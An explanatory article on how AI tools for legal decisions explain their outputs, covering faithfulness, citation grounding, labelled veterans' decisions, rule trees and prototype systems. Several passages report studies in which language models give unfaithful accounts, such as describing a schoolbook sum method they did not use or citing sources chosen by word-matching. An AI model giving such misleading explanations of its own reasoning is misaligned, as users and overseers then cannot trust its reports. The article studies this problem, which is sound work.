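# How AI Tools for Legal Decisions Explain Themselves with Evidence, Legal Rules and Citations

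## What a legal decision-support system has to explain

A legal decision-support system is software that recommends, predicts or drafts the outcome of a legal case, or of one issue in it, for a person who has to make a decision. That person may be a judge, an official at a benefits agency, a lawyer advising a client, or someone pursuing a claim without a lawyer. An output such as "claim denied" gives them little basis for a decision, so many systems add an explanation that sets out the evidence, the reasoning from it, the legal rule and the sources cited. The explanation should help the user tell a right answer from a wrong one and should also reflect what actually produced the answer, but it can do either without the other.

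### Tasks and users

Some systems predict how a court will rule. *Vichara* (2026) presents one for Indian appeals. The system uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to extract the separate legal determinations in a case, then predicts the result and writes an explanation.

Other systems check a case against a list of requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe the Default Assistant, a prototype they built with judges and attorneys of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court enters a default judgment when the defendant never responds. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes on each debt-collection case, checking more than a dozen statutory requirements in files that average about 55 pages. The tool marks each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"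 and leaves the decision to the attorney or judge. China's "smart courts" go further and use AI to find the relevant laws and precedents and draft decisions in simple cases, according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026).

Different users need different things explained. *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) describes the work of adjudicators and of claimants without a lawyer as mirror images. The claimant has to find a legal claim that fits the problem and assert the facts it requires, while the adjudicator has to identify the claim and draw out the same facts. Both then need to know whether those facts, if accepted, would be enough and how likely the claim is to succeed. A claimant is usually helped most by a contrastive explanation, which shows what is missing or why the chances are so low. A litigator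 may also want to know that a certain judge tends to rule a certain way, but this doesn't help an adjudicator, who must justify the decision on its merits.

Surveys of AI use give only a rough idea of how many people this concerns. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed randomly selected US federal judges. Of the 112 who responded, 61.6% use at least one AI tool in their judicial work and 5.4% use one daily (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026). They use AI most often for legal research (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026), which need not involve any recommendation about the outcome. Among litigants, Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in 2026 in two California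 counties (KQED, *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, 2026).

### How a legal decision is put together

Walker (2007), in *Discovering the Logic of Legal Reasoning*, describes the structure that an explanation has to match. A legal rule has the form "if these conditions hold, this conclusion follows". Each condition can have conditions of its own, so the rule forms a tree, with AND where every branch must hold, OR where one is enough, and UNLESS for exceptions and defences. At the start of a case every condition is undecided. The parties bring evidence, and the factfinder (a judge, jury or official) assesses how plausible it is and what it shows when taken together. The factfinder then applies a standard of proof to turn that assessment into a finding. Under the "preponderance" standard, the factfinder must find a condition true if the evidence as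 a whole favours it to any degree, and false if the evidence weighs against it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of persuasion loses.

To win compensation for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a US veteran must prove that the disorder is "service-connected". The rule tree in *Automatic Classification of Rhetorical Roles for Sentences* (Walker, Pillaipakkamnatt and colleagues, 2019) requires all three of these conditions: a medical diagnosis of PTSD, credible supporting evidence that the claimed stressful event in service occurred, and medical evidence linking the current symptoms to that event. A veteran who loses at a regional office can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides the facts for itself. The Board must give written reasons that state which evidence it found persuasive or unpersuasive, assess the credibility and weight of all the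 material evidence, and explain why it rejected any evidence in the veteran's favour.

Its decisions therefore contain every part of the argument in writing. Walker and colleagues labelled 50 of these decisions by hand, sorting the sentences into five types.

| Sentence type | What it does | Example from a PTSD decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sentence | States whether a condition of a legal rule is met in the case | "The most probative evidence fails to link the Veteran's claimed acquired psychiatric disorder" to his service |
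| Evidence sentence | Reports testimony, a document or other evidence | An examiner gave the opinion that the veteran "clearly had a preexisting psychiatric disability" when he enlisted |
| Reasoning sentence | Tells how the factfinder weighed the evidence to reach a finding | A clinician's opinions on the cause are "credible based on their internal consistency" and her duty to be truthful |
| Legal-rule sentence | States a legal rule in the abstract, without applying it | Service connection generally takes proof of a present disability, of its origin or worsening in service, and of a link between them |
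| Citation sentence | Refers to a statute, precedent or other source | "See Dalton v. Nicholson, 21 Vet. App. 23, 38 (2007)" |

The finding sentence connects the evidence and reasoning specific to this veteran to a condition in the rule tree, which applies to every veteran. Legal rules and citations are often the same across tens of thousands of cases, so a system could reproduce them perfectly and still get the individual claim wrong. A user who wants to catch errors is therefore helped most by the findings, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

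### Why model weights mean little to a lawyer

Many prediction systems contain nothing that corresponds to this structure. A machine-learning model trained on past decisions typically learns numerical weights for features of the text, such as how often certain short word sequences occur. If these weights were listed as an explanation for a veteran's claim, the list might show that the phrase "private physician" raised the prediction slightly and "separation examination" lowered it. No condition in the rule tree concerns how often a phrase occurs, and the veteran's lawyer could not answer the list with evidence or argument.

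Based on this objection, Branting requires every concept in an explanation to be either legally meaningful, with an understandable connection to an authoritative rule, or grounded in the facts of the case, such as persons, actions or relationships. Connection weights meet neither condition, though he grants that they may help engineers verify a system. His example comes from disputes over internet domain names, where a complainant has to show that the name is confusingly similar to a trademark. Anyone can check whether the domain name contains the entire trademark, and that fact plainly bears on the legal condition. Recurring fact patterns like this one, which strengthen or weaken a claim, are called factual features or factors. Branting proposes two-stage models that first extract these factors from the text and then derive the outcome from them.

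The requirement governs the vocabulary of an explanation but does not guarantee that the explanation is true of the system. Branting warns that after-the-fact explanations of an opaque model may mislead users about the basis of a prediction. In *Explainable NLLP*, a survey of 40 papers on explaining legal language software, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation should set out the legal reasoning or the model's own decision process. Some scholars answer that only the legal outcome needs explaining. Resck and colleagues want both, because legal reasons show whether a result stands up in law, while users need to know the model's process to find out whether it is biased. That seems right, but a system then has to supply separate evidence for each.

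### Correct, grounded, plausible, faithful

Four qualities are easy to confuse. An answer is *correct* if it is right in law and on the facts. A citation is *grounded* if the cited source supports the statement it accompanies. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the person reading it, usually a lawyer. It is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what caused the system's output.

In an invented example, a veteran claims PTSD from an ambush on his convoy. The issue is whether credible supporting evidence shows that the ambush happened. His unit's log, Exhibit 3, records it. The system answers that the condition is met because the log records the ambush, and cites Exhibit 3. We assume that all four qualities hold here. Each row below changes the example so that exactly one fails.

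| What changes | Correct | Grounded | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibit 7, which the system overlooked, corrects the log: the ambush hit another unit's convoy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system misreads a payroll entry in Exhibit 5 as a record of the ambush, relies on it and cites it | Yes | No | Yes, until someone opens Exhibit 5 | Yes |
| The explanation gives the system's real reason: a large veterans' organisation filed the claim, as the cover page shows | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
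| The wording stays as it was, but the organisation's name drove the answer and the log played no part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Correctness is less simple in practice than in the table, because lawyers disagree. When trained law students labelled the debt cases for Worledge and colleagues, they agreed 88% of the time on whether a claim met the requirement about the date of last payment and the time limit for suing. The researchers settled disagreements by taking the majority of three labels. In studies of this kind, the "correct" answer is often the one most annotators chose.

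*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes a real-world version of the payroll error. A tool might correctly answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The study calls this "misgrounded" and counts it as a hallucination even though the answer is right. It also judges groundedness by a lawyer's standard. If a tool retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and summarises it accurately, computer scientists might call the answer grounded, but a lawyer could not rely on it.

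Unfaithfulness is harder to spot because, as the table's last row shows, it changes nothing on the screen. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for it in citations in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, adapting a method that Wallat and colleagues had published in 2025. They had a small open model answer general-knowledge questions from five retrieved passages, citing one passage per sentence. Then they copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. On three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the claims, although the original source was still available. In one case, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film, but after the change it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model was matching words to find something to cite, so the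 citation was a poor guide to where its answer came from. Legal citations have the same weakness in principle, because a model can name a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on, as Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) point out in *Cited but Not Consulted*.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require of a fully faithful explanation that the stated steps matter to the answer, that the answer depends on them, and that no important cause is missing. The explanation need not describe every internal computation. They add that the reasoning should be sound. This fits less well with the idea of faithfulness, and they concede that it is not strictly required, because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise notes that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful explanation.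 A faithful account of bad reasoning can be very useful to a user trying to catch mistakes.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), research on text generation has traditionally used "faithfulness" to mean that the input supports the output, while research on model reasoning uses it to mean that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. The older sense is groundedness, so a high "faithfulness" score in that sense is not evidence about what drove an answer.

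### Where explanations come from

How far a user can trust an explanation depends a good deal on how the system produces it. The simplest method is to copy passages from the input and present them as the reason for the output, which researchers call a rationale. The Default Assistant works partly in this way. A language model selects quotes and tables from the court filings that are relevant to a requirement. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the original documents, replaces it with an exact copy, and discards any it cannot find. The model is then given the remaining passages and writes its recommendation. The user can be confident that the quoted words are in the file, but not that they prove the point or that the model would have answered differently without them.

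A rule engine is a program that applies rules people have written in formal code, and it can list the rules it applied. Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*, built one to help police agencies check whether they may process or share data under EU law. An official describes the situation in a form. The engine tests which legal articles apply, whether the situation complies with them and whether an exception overrides them, then concludes that the action is obligatory, prohibited, permitted or optional. It justifies the conclusion by listing the legal sources behind the rules that led to it. If no rule applies, the system prompts the official for the facts most likely to settle the matter. It logs any conflict between rules for an expert.

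This kind of trace is faithful, at least for the step from coded facts to conclusion, because the rules it lists are the ones that produced the result. It does not guarantee that the official described the situation properly or that the programmers translated the law correctly. The system also covers only enacted law. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues left out case law partly because a precedent seldom has a single authoritative wording to encode.

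Text written by a language model is the most flexible source of explanations and the least reliable. It may be a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or an explanation added afterwards. Either can look exactly like a judge's reasons. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model combined a memorised approximation with a calculation, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits, the method taught in schools. The answer was right, and the explanation was plausible but left out much of what had happened.

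Models' explanations of their own answers do carry information about how the models decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether these explanations help a second model predict what the first will do on other inputs. The explanations made the predictions more accurate for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But the gain is an average, and a judge deciding a single case cannot tell from the text whether that particular explanation is faithful.

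Many systems mix these sources, and the user has to know which part came from which. On the Default Assistant's screen, for example, one explanation states that the plaintiff alleges a last payment on 12/04/2022, and beneath it is the sentence from page 2 of the complaint that gives the date. The language model wrote the explanation, and the software copied the quote. A clerk can compare the two in seconds to see whether the complaint contains the allegation, though the comparison doesn't show how the model works. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier experiments had suggested that explanations hinting at a model's reasoning can increase overreliance, where people accept a system's output when it is wrong. Explanations that let people verify the answer can reduce it, the experiments suggested.

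## Annotated decisions and the automatic labelling of sentences

Software has to recognise the findings, evidence and reasoning in a case before it can show them to a user. Researchers train it on decisions that people have labelled sentence by sentence. For disputes about facts, the best-known collection is the 50 veterans' decisions that Walker and colleagues labelled in 2019. Later researchers have used this collection to test several generations of software.

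### The veterans' decisions

All 50 decisions concern claims for PTSD that the Board of Veterans' Appeals decided between 2013 and 2017. Walker and colleagues extracted every sentence that addressed the factual issues, 6,153 in total. Pairs of trained law students labelled them, following a written protocol for each sentence type, and a law professor reviewed the results. Evidence sentences are the most common type, with 2,419. Only 490 sentences, about 8%, state a finding.

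*Caluza v. Brown* (1995) explains the Board's duty to give the reasons that these sentences record. The Board's findings of fact tend to survive appeal, because the court that hears appeals from the Board can set them aside only if they are "clearly erroneous", and the next court up generally reviews only questions of law. A veteran's representative therefore has good reason to study how the Board weighs evidence, but the Board issued 85,288 decisions in fiscal year 2018, more than anyone could read.

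### From a rule tree to an explanation

The labels become useful once they connect to the legal rule. This is the top of the rule tree for a service-connected disability, slightly simplified:

```
The veteran has a service-connected disability
|
+-- AND: a present disability
|     +-- OR: PTSD, with a medical diagnosis that meets the regulation
|     +-- OR: another disability, under its own rules
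|
+-- AND: an injury or disease that began or worsened in service
|     +-- OR: for PTSD, credible supporting evidence of the claimed
|     |       stressful event
|     +-- OR: for another disability, its own rules
|
+-- AND: a causal link between the two
      +-- OR: for PTSD, medical evidence linking current symptoms
      |       to the event
      +-- OR: for another disability, its own rules
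```

Walker drew such trees for the law of battery in 2007 and called them "implication trees". A finding sentence states whether one condition in the tree is true. In one of the 50 decisions, the Board found that the most probative evidence did not link the veteran's disorder to his service, which makes the third condition false. Because AND joins the three conditions, the claim fails whatever the Board decides about the other two. The evidence and reasoning sentences explain how the Board reached that finding.

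Software can assemble a short explanation by picking sentences of each type. Walker and colleagues print four labelled sentences from this decision. Put together and shortened, they read:

> Service connection generally requires a present disability, its origin or worsening in service, and a link between the two. The clinician's opinions on the cause are credible because they are consistent and she had a duty to be truthful. The most probative evidence fails to link the veteran's psychiatric disorder to his service. See *Dalton v. Nicholson* (2007); *Caluza v. Brown* (1995).

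This explanation is readable, and every sentence comes from the decision, but it leaves out what the clinician said. The evidence sentence that Walker and colleagues print as an example comes from another veteran's case, so adding it would make the explanation false, even though it would look complete. The labels also don't record whether the clinician's opinion was the evidence that defeated the claim, or which point of law the two precedents support. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) reports that most later collections also mark the role of each sentence but generally leave out which sentences support which.

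For *Extractive Summarization of Legal Decisions using Multi-task Learning and Maximal Marginal Relevance* (2022), annotators summarised legal decisions about PTSD by selecting six to ten sentences from each. These included one to three reasoning sentences, which connected the outcome to the facts, and one to three evidence sentences, which supported that reasoning.

### Scripts built on attribution cues

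Lawyers recognise a finding partly by who is asserting it. In "The Board finds that the veteran currently has PTSD", the words "finds that" signal an assertion, "the Board" identifies who makes it, and the rest is its content. Walker and colleagues use the term "finding-attribution cues" for the words before the content. Evidence sentences tend to use the past tense and refer to a witness or document. Legal-rule sentences use "a veteran" rather than "the Veteran" and often contain words like "if" or "when". The cues for a finding are not specific to PTSD, so they might also work for other disabilities and perhaps in other areas of law.

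The researchers studied the 58 finding sentences in five decisions and wrote simple search scripts to test how well a few cues could identify such sentences. They then ran the scripts on the reasons sections of the other 45 decisions, which contain 5,422 sentences, including 358 finding sentences.

| What the script looks for | Sentences flagged | Actual findings among them | Precision | Recall |
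|---|---|---|---|---|
| "finds", "concludes" or "grants" | 214 | 129 | 0.603 | 0.360 |
| "preponderance of the evidence" or "weight of the evidence" | 67 | 46 | 0.687 | 0.128 |
| The same two phrases, leaving out sentences worded like legal rules | 48 | 43 | 0.896 | 0.120 |
| All of these words and phrases, leaving out sentences worded like legal rules | 241 | 156 | 0.647 | 0.436 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are findings. For the best script, in the last row, precision is 156 out of 241, or 0.647. Recall is the share of all findings that the script flagged, here 156 out of 358, or 0.436. Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The best script's F1 is 0.52.

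The third row shows the effect of adding legal knowledge. Judges use "preponderance of the evidence" both when they apply the standard of proof and when they describe it. Leaving out sentences with words such as "must determine" removed 16 of the 18 legal-rule sentences that the script had wrongly flagged as findings, but also removed three real findings.

### Trained classifiers

Walker and colleagues also trained standard machine-learning programs on 90% of the labelled sentences and tested them on the rest, averaging the results over ten random splits. The programs learned from single words and from sequences of two or three words. The two best programs labelled 85.7% of sentences correctly across all types.

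When the task was only to separate findings from all other sentences, the best program reached 96.8% accuracy. A program that always answered "not a finding" would score 91.5%, so precision and recall are more informative here. Of the sentences the best program flagged, 85% were findings, and it caught 74% of all findings. These results were far better than the scripts', though they took about ten times as much labelled text. The researchers split the data by sentence, so the programs could train and test on sentences from the same decision, which may have made the scores somewhat too high.

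Reasoning sentences were the hardest type to label. A test set contained 72 of them on average, and one of the two best programs labelled about 37 correctly and 21 as evidence. Reasoning and evidence are easy to confuse because a judge who explains why a medical report is convincing usually also describes the report.

### When a labelling error matters

How much these errors matter depends on what the labels are for. A lawyer might search past decisions for arguments about conflicting medical opinions. The best script wrongly flagged 85 sentences as findings, but 68 of them were reasoning sentences, which show how the Board weighed a piece of evidence and may be what the lawyer is looking for. The lawyer can also tolerate missing half of the relevant decisions if the other half contains good examples.

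The same errors can harm veterans if a tool uses the labels to estimate a claim's chances, because a veteran who relies on a wrong estimate might bring a hopeless appeal or give up on a good one. The Board may call a doctor's opinion credible and still deny the claim because nothing confirms the stressful event. A tool that mistakes the first statement for a finding could count the denied claim as a successful one. Missed findings can also distort the estimate. For example, the script's list includes "grants" but not "denies", so the findings it catches may come disproportionately from successful claims.

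Walker and Strong (2023), in *Toward Implementation Science*, tested the search use on a larger scale. They trained a simple neural network on the 50 decisions and used it to label 10,003 new ones, containing 1.36 million sentences. The whole job took about 24 hours on a laptop. They then selected the 449 decisions with at least four findings that mentioned PTSD, and a practising attorney checked the labels in a sample of 25. All 25 decided PTSD claims, and 84% of the sentences labelled as findings were findings, but the network correctly labelled only 149 of the 279 reasoning sentences.

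One recurring error arose because the training decisions were about whether a veteran's PTSD was connected to service, while many of the new ones were about how severe it was. Decisions about severity contain sentences that quote the regulation's list of symptoms for each disability rating. The network labelled 55 such sentences as evidence, apparently mistaking the listed symptoms for the veteran's own. An explanation with this error would list symptoms for a claimant that nobody had reported.

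### Language models as annotators

The programs described so far need thousands of labelled sentences, but large language models can try the task with only a definition of each sentence type. In *Unlocking Practical Applications in Legal Domain*, Savelka (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, one-sentence definitions and asked it to label the veterans' decisions in batches of 50 sentences. For comparison, he trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the labelled data. The table gives F1 scores, with the 2019 results alongside.

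| Sentence type | Best word-based program (Walker and colleagues) | GPT-3.5, definitions only (Savelka) | RoBERTa, trained on labelled decisions (Savelka) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Legal rule | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Evidence | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Finding | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

All three did best on citations, which have a standard format, and worst on findings and reasoning, which matter most to someone checking a decision. Of the 1,659 sentences GPT-3.5 labelled as reasoning, only 504 were reasoning and 654 were evidence. Later in 2023, *The unreasonable effectiveness of large language models in zero-shot semantic annotation* reported that GPT-4, also working from definitions alone, did as well as a conventional machine-learning program trained on the labelled decisions, but not as well as the trained RoBERTa. In a test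 on ten of the decisions, labelling sentences one at a time instead of 50 at a time raised F1 only from 0.80 to 0.81 and cost 12.6 times as much.

These models are now outdated. More recent studies use other courts and labels, so their scores don't directly show how much progress there has been on the veterans' decisions. For *HKJudge*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate students in legal linguistics label some 290,000 sentences from 4,000 Hong Kong criminal judgments. Their scheme has 26 types and separates, for example, reasoning that relies on precedent from reasoning that relies on an ordinance. Small models trained on these labels chose the right type for about 64% of sentences. Without such training, two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 77.2% and 76.8%. Xuan and colleagues judge that all the models fall noticeably short of the expert annotators,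 who had to exceed 80% accuracy in training before their labels counted. The annotators also found some sentences difficult. For example, when a defence lawyer "accepted" that his client had caused a loss, it was unclear whether this was an admission or a neutral description.

Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck (2026) found the opposite ranking in *It Depends on the Task*. They labelled 8,391 sentences from 100 Dutch decisions as facts, submissions by the parties, reasoning, ruling or none of these. Small Dutch models trained on the labels beat three general-purpose language models that received only instructions and examples. But those three were small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

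The best Dutch system had an average F1 of 0.68 across the five categories. In the simplest set-up, the best model mislabelled a third of the test sentences, and 61% of its errors were about whether a sentence had any of the four roles. The GPT tests on the veterans' decisions avoided this problem because the researchers removed the 478 sentences that fitted no type. A tool that reads whole decisions cannot remove such sentences, so the scores in the table above are probably higher than a user would get.

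Sheth and colleagues also suggest which kind of accuracy each use requires. A summary of the facts should have high recall, since leaving out a key fact is worse than including a superfluous sentence. A tool that uses the facts to look up the relevant statute needs high precision, because a stray sentence of the court's reasoning can reveal which statute applies. They did not test these recommendations in those uses.

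Some systems build directly on such labels. *Vichara*, the system for Indian appeals, first uses a small trained neural network to sort sentences into seven roles. The roles come from *Identification of Rhetorical Roles of Sentences in Indian Legal Judgments* (2019) and include facts, arguments, statutes, precedents and the reasons for the decision. Evidence and findings of fact have no roles of their own, so the labels cannot show how a court got from a witness's testimony to an established fact.

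### From sentences to whole findings

With stronger language models, researchers can skip the sentence labels and extract each finding together with its reasons. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) did this for 12,375 appeals against refusals of US employment-based immigration petitions. An applicant who claims "extraordinary ability", for instance, must meet at least three of ten criteria and then pass an overall assessment. For each criterion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded the kinds of evidence the applicant offered, the appeals office's finding and the passages that gave its reasons. This produced 45,290 findings, each linked to a condition of the legal rule.

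The appeals office found the condition met in 18% of these findings and not met in 56%. In another 20% it declined to decide because a different issue had already settled the case. In a rule tree, once one of several conditions joined by AND has failed, the others no longer affect the result. A system that recorded only "met" or "not met" would have to label these undecided conditions with an answer the office never gave.

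Afsharrad ran the extraction twice, once from the original PDF files and once from a transcription. The two runs disagreed on at least one important field in 27.5% of the decisions, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled the differences. The runs agreed about 97% of the time on the type of visa and the outcome, and 91% of the time on how far the appeals office disagreed with the original officer. Since the same model did both runs, it could have made the same mistake twice, so these figures measure consistency better than accuracy. Immigration-law experts checked 500 records against the decisions and judged all of them "correct and reasonable". That is encouraging, although people checking a finished answer may be more lenient than people writing their own.

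### Sentences that explain a statutory term

Rule trees contain terms whose meaning is open to dispute. US labour law, for example, defines an "enterprise" partly by its "common business purpose", and it may be unclear whether two restaurants owned by one person in the same city have such a purpose. Lawyers look for the answer in earlier cases, but many sentences that mention the term, such as "The third test is 'common business purpose'", don't explain it. A sentence saying that common ownership alone is not enough helps answer the restaurant question.

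Savelka and Ashley (2021), in *Discovering Explanatory Sentences in Legal Case Decisions Using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained software to find sentences that help explain statutory terms. They collected 26,959 sentences mentioning 42 such terms, and law students rated each sentence's value for explaining the term as high, certain, potential or none. The researchers then trained three versions of RoBERTa to rank the sentences. One took only the sentence as input, another took the sentence and the term, and the third took the sentence and the whole statutory provision.

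To score a ranking, the researchers gave each sentence 3, 2, 1 or 0 points according to its value and divided the points at position *i* by log₂(*i* + 1), so a high-value sentence adds 3 points in first place but only 1.5 in third. They then divided the total by a perfect ranking's total, so a perfect ranking scores 1. For the top ten sentences, a random order scored 0.43 and a standard keyword method 0.54. The model given only the sentence scored 0.59, the one also given the term 0.69, and the one given the sentence and the whole provision 0.71.

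The last model learned to rank sentences lower when they merely repeat the statute. It did poorly where many sentences used the term in a different sense, as when "navigation equipment" refers to aircraft instead of ships. The ratings show which sentences law students consider useful. Savelka and Ashley did not test whether lawyers who read the top results interpret the statute more accurately.

### Whose reasons the labels recover

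These experiments compare the software's labels or rankings with those of human annotators. They do not directly test whether explanations help users catch errors. Accurate labels could well help, because users can go straight to the evidence and reasoning that need checking, but a tribunal's reasons can also be wrong, and the labels do not show when they are.

The labels identify the reasons that a tribunal stated in a past case, but a system could display those reasons beside a prediction it reached in some other way. The labels explain the system's own answer only if the system derives that answer from them, for example by extracting findings on each condition and working through the rule tree.

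## Prototype systems that reason through legal rules and factual features

Several research groups have built prototypes that derive the outcome of a case from its facts or findings, so that an explanation can show the steps the software followed. In some, people enter the facts and write the rules, while in others a machine-learning model does one or both.

### Domain-name disputes in SCALE

A trademark owner can complain to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, when someone else registers a domain name that resembles the trademark. A panel transfers the name to the complainant if three conditions hold: the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, its holder has no rights or legitimate interests in it, and the holder registered and uses it in bad faith.

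In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) describe SCALE, a two-stage model for these disputes. They wanted to let agencies build such systems without paying legal experts to design the factual features. The method has four steps.

1. Annotate a few decisions. Two annotators without legal training labelled the panels' reasons in 25 decisions, out of a collection of about 16,000. They marked the role of each passage (a factual finding, for example), the condition it concerned, and the factual feature it expressed, such as "the domain name contains the entire trademark". On six decisions that both of them labelled, they chose the same feature 76% of the time.
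2. Project the labels onto the whole collection. Software represented each of 2.64 million sentences as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences of similar meaning. It grouped the sentences into 512 clusters and copied each label to the clusters that held the closest matches to the labelled passages.
3. Train a separate model for each of 46 factual features. Each one learns to predict from the text of a case whether its feature is present.
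4. Predict the outcome from the features.

The projection saves effort but introduces errors. A sentence finding that the panel was properly constituted gets almost the same numbers as one finding that it was not, although they have opposite legal effects. The team tried to compensate by recording whether each labelled passage affirmed or denied its feature.

A 2012 dispute over the trademark TURBOFIRE shows the reasoning that such a system has to reproduce. Two of the domain names contained the whole mark with a dash between "turbo" and "fire", and the panel disregarded the dash. It concluded that the names were confusingly similar to the mark. Several names led to online shops selling products like the complainant's, which told against any legitimate interest. The panel also found that the holder was diverting the complainant's visitors for commercial gain, which counts as bad faith. As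 a rule tree, with the factual features at the bottom, the case looks like this:

```
Transfer the domain names to the complainant
|
+-- AND: confusingly similar to the trademark
|     +-- the names contain the whole mark, apart from a dash
|
+-- AND: no rights or legitimate interests
|     +-- the names lead to shops selling similar products
|
+-- AND: registered and used in bad faith
      +-- the holder diverts the complainant's visitors for profit
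```

Such a tree can help a complainant who has left something out. Branting proposes that if a complaint never states that the domain name contains the mark, the system should point this out and list other features that would satisfy the condition, such as the mark combined with a disparaging word. It could illustrate each feature with passages from earlier cases.

The tested version of SCALE did not work through this whole tree. The team had not finished labelling how panels ruled on each condition, so SCALE predicted only the overall result, using a learned model made up of many small decision trees to combine the features. An explanation with separate verdicts on the three conditions would have described the law correctly, but not how the program reached its answer.

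The published scores also need careful interpretation. When the team predicted outcomes from the projected labels in an early test, 97% of the predicted transfers were correct, but only 30% of the predicted refusals were. In another test, a program that used short word sequences from the findings sections reached an F1 of 0.971. Complainants won about 91% of the cases, so always answering "transfer" would score about 0.95. The program scored 0.815 on a stricter measure, which is 0 for guesses unrelated to the outcome and 1 for perfect predictions.

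Both tests used passages in which the panel explains its decision. The results show that software can recognise an outcome already reflected in the text, which is much easier than predicting one from a complaint. The method also needs such passages for training, so it cannot work where tribunals publish results without findings.

There is little evidence on whether explanations of this kind help users. The team's other design, which highlighted influential passages, did not measurably help users in a test with 61 people. Branting calls the field "woefully deficient" in studies of what litigants without lawyers need.

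### A hand-built model of the right to a fair trial

Researchers at the University of Liverpool combine a language model with a hand-built model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Legal experts helped set out which factors settle each legal issue and how the issues together determine whether a state violated the article. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights* that the language model, H-BERT, uses the text of a case to fill in the lowest-level factors, and fixed logic then derives the verdict.

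Readers can inspect the path from the leaves to the verdict. The system connects each leaf to the facts of the case using attention weights, which indicate the parts of the text that the language model weighted most. This connection lacks the logical certainty of the steps from leaf to verdict.

To create training data, 27 final-year law students read the legal reasoning in the Court's judgments and marked 23 points of the structure as present, absent or not addressed. They agreed on about 90% of the labels. In a second study, 41 law and computer science students read only the facts and predicted whether the Court would find a violation. They agreed about 70% of the time, not far above chance. The two tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the work is much easier when students can read the Court's reasoning. The first study had no reference labels from experienced lawyers, so agreement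 among the students is the main evidence that its labels are right.

Such systems have been weakest at identifying the factors that their rules depend on. According to Mumford and colleagues, rule-based models can exceed 90% accuracy, while machine learning applied directly to these cases rarely gets above 80%. But the first hybrid that researchers tried was over 90% accurate when people supplied the factors and below 70% when software extracted them. Language models have improved greatly since then, and preliminary results for the Liverpool system are encouraging, especially where training data are scarce.

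A model that identifies individual factors accurately can still produce many flawed explanations. If a verdict depends on ten leaf factors and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). Some of the mistakes will not change the verdict, but the explanation will still contain a false statement about the case.

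### Rule engines that list their rules

A person usually enters the facts into a rule engine, which removes the risk that a model misreads the file. The engine that Bouche-Pillon and colleagues built for police data includes Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which applies when police process sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. The processing must be strictly necessary and include safeguards for the person's rights. It must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has made public.

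The researchers had to add rules that the article leaves implicit. They encoded a default rule that prohibits processing sensitive data, and another that lets the permission override this default when its conditions hold. These additions are sensible interpretations, but they are not part of the article's text.

The engine marks a case as decided when the satisfied rules are consistent. For instance, an obligation and a permission together give an obligation. A permission and a prohibition contradict each other, so a case with both is undecided. The system then displays the conflicting rules and prompts the user to choose which should prevail. It stores the choice as a temporary rule until an expert has checked it.

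A case is also undecided if some rules apply but none has all its conditions met. The system then turns each applicable rule into a series of yes-or-no tests to find what is missing. A simple version stops at the first unmet condition, so an official might confirm that the processing is necessary, run the system again, and only then learn that one of the three grounds is missing as well. The improved version sets aside each unmet condition and continues, so it can ask for all the missing facts at once.

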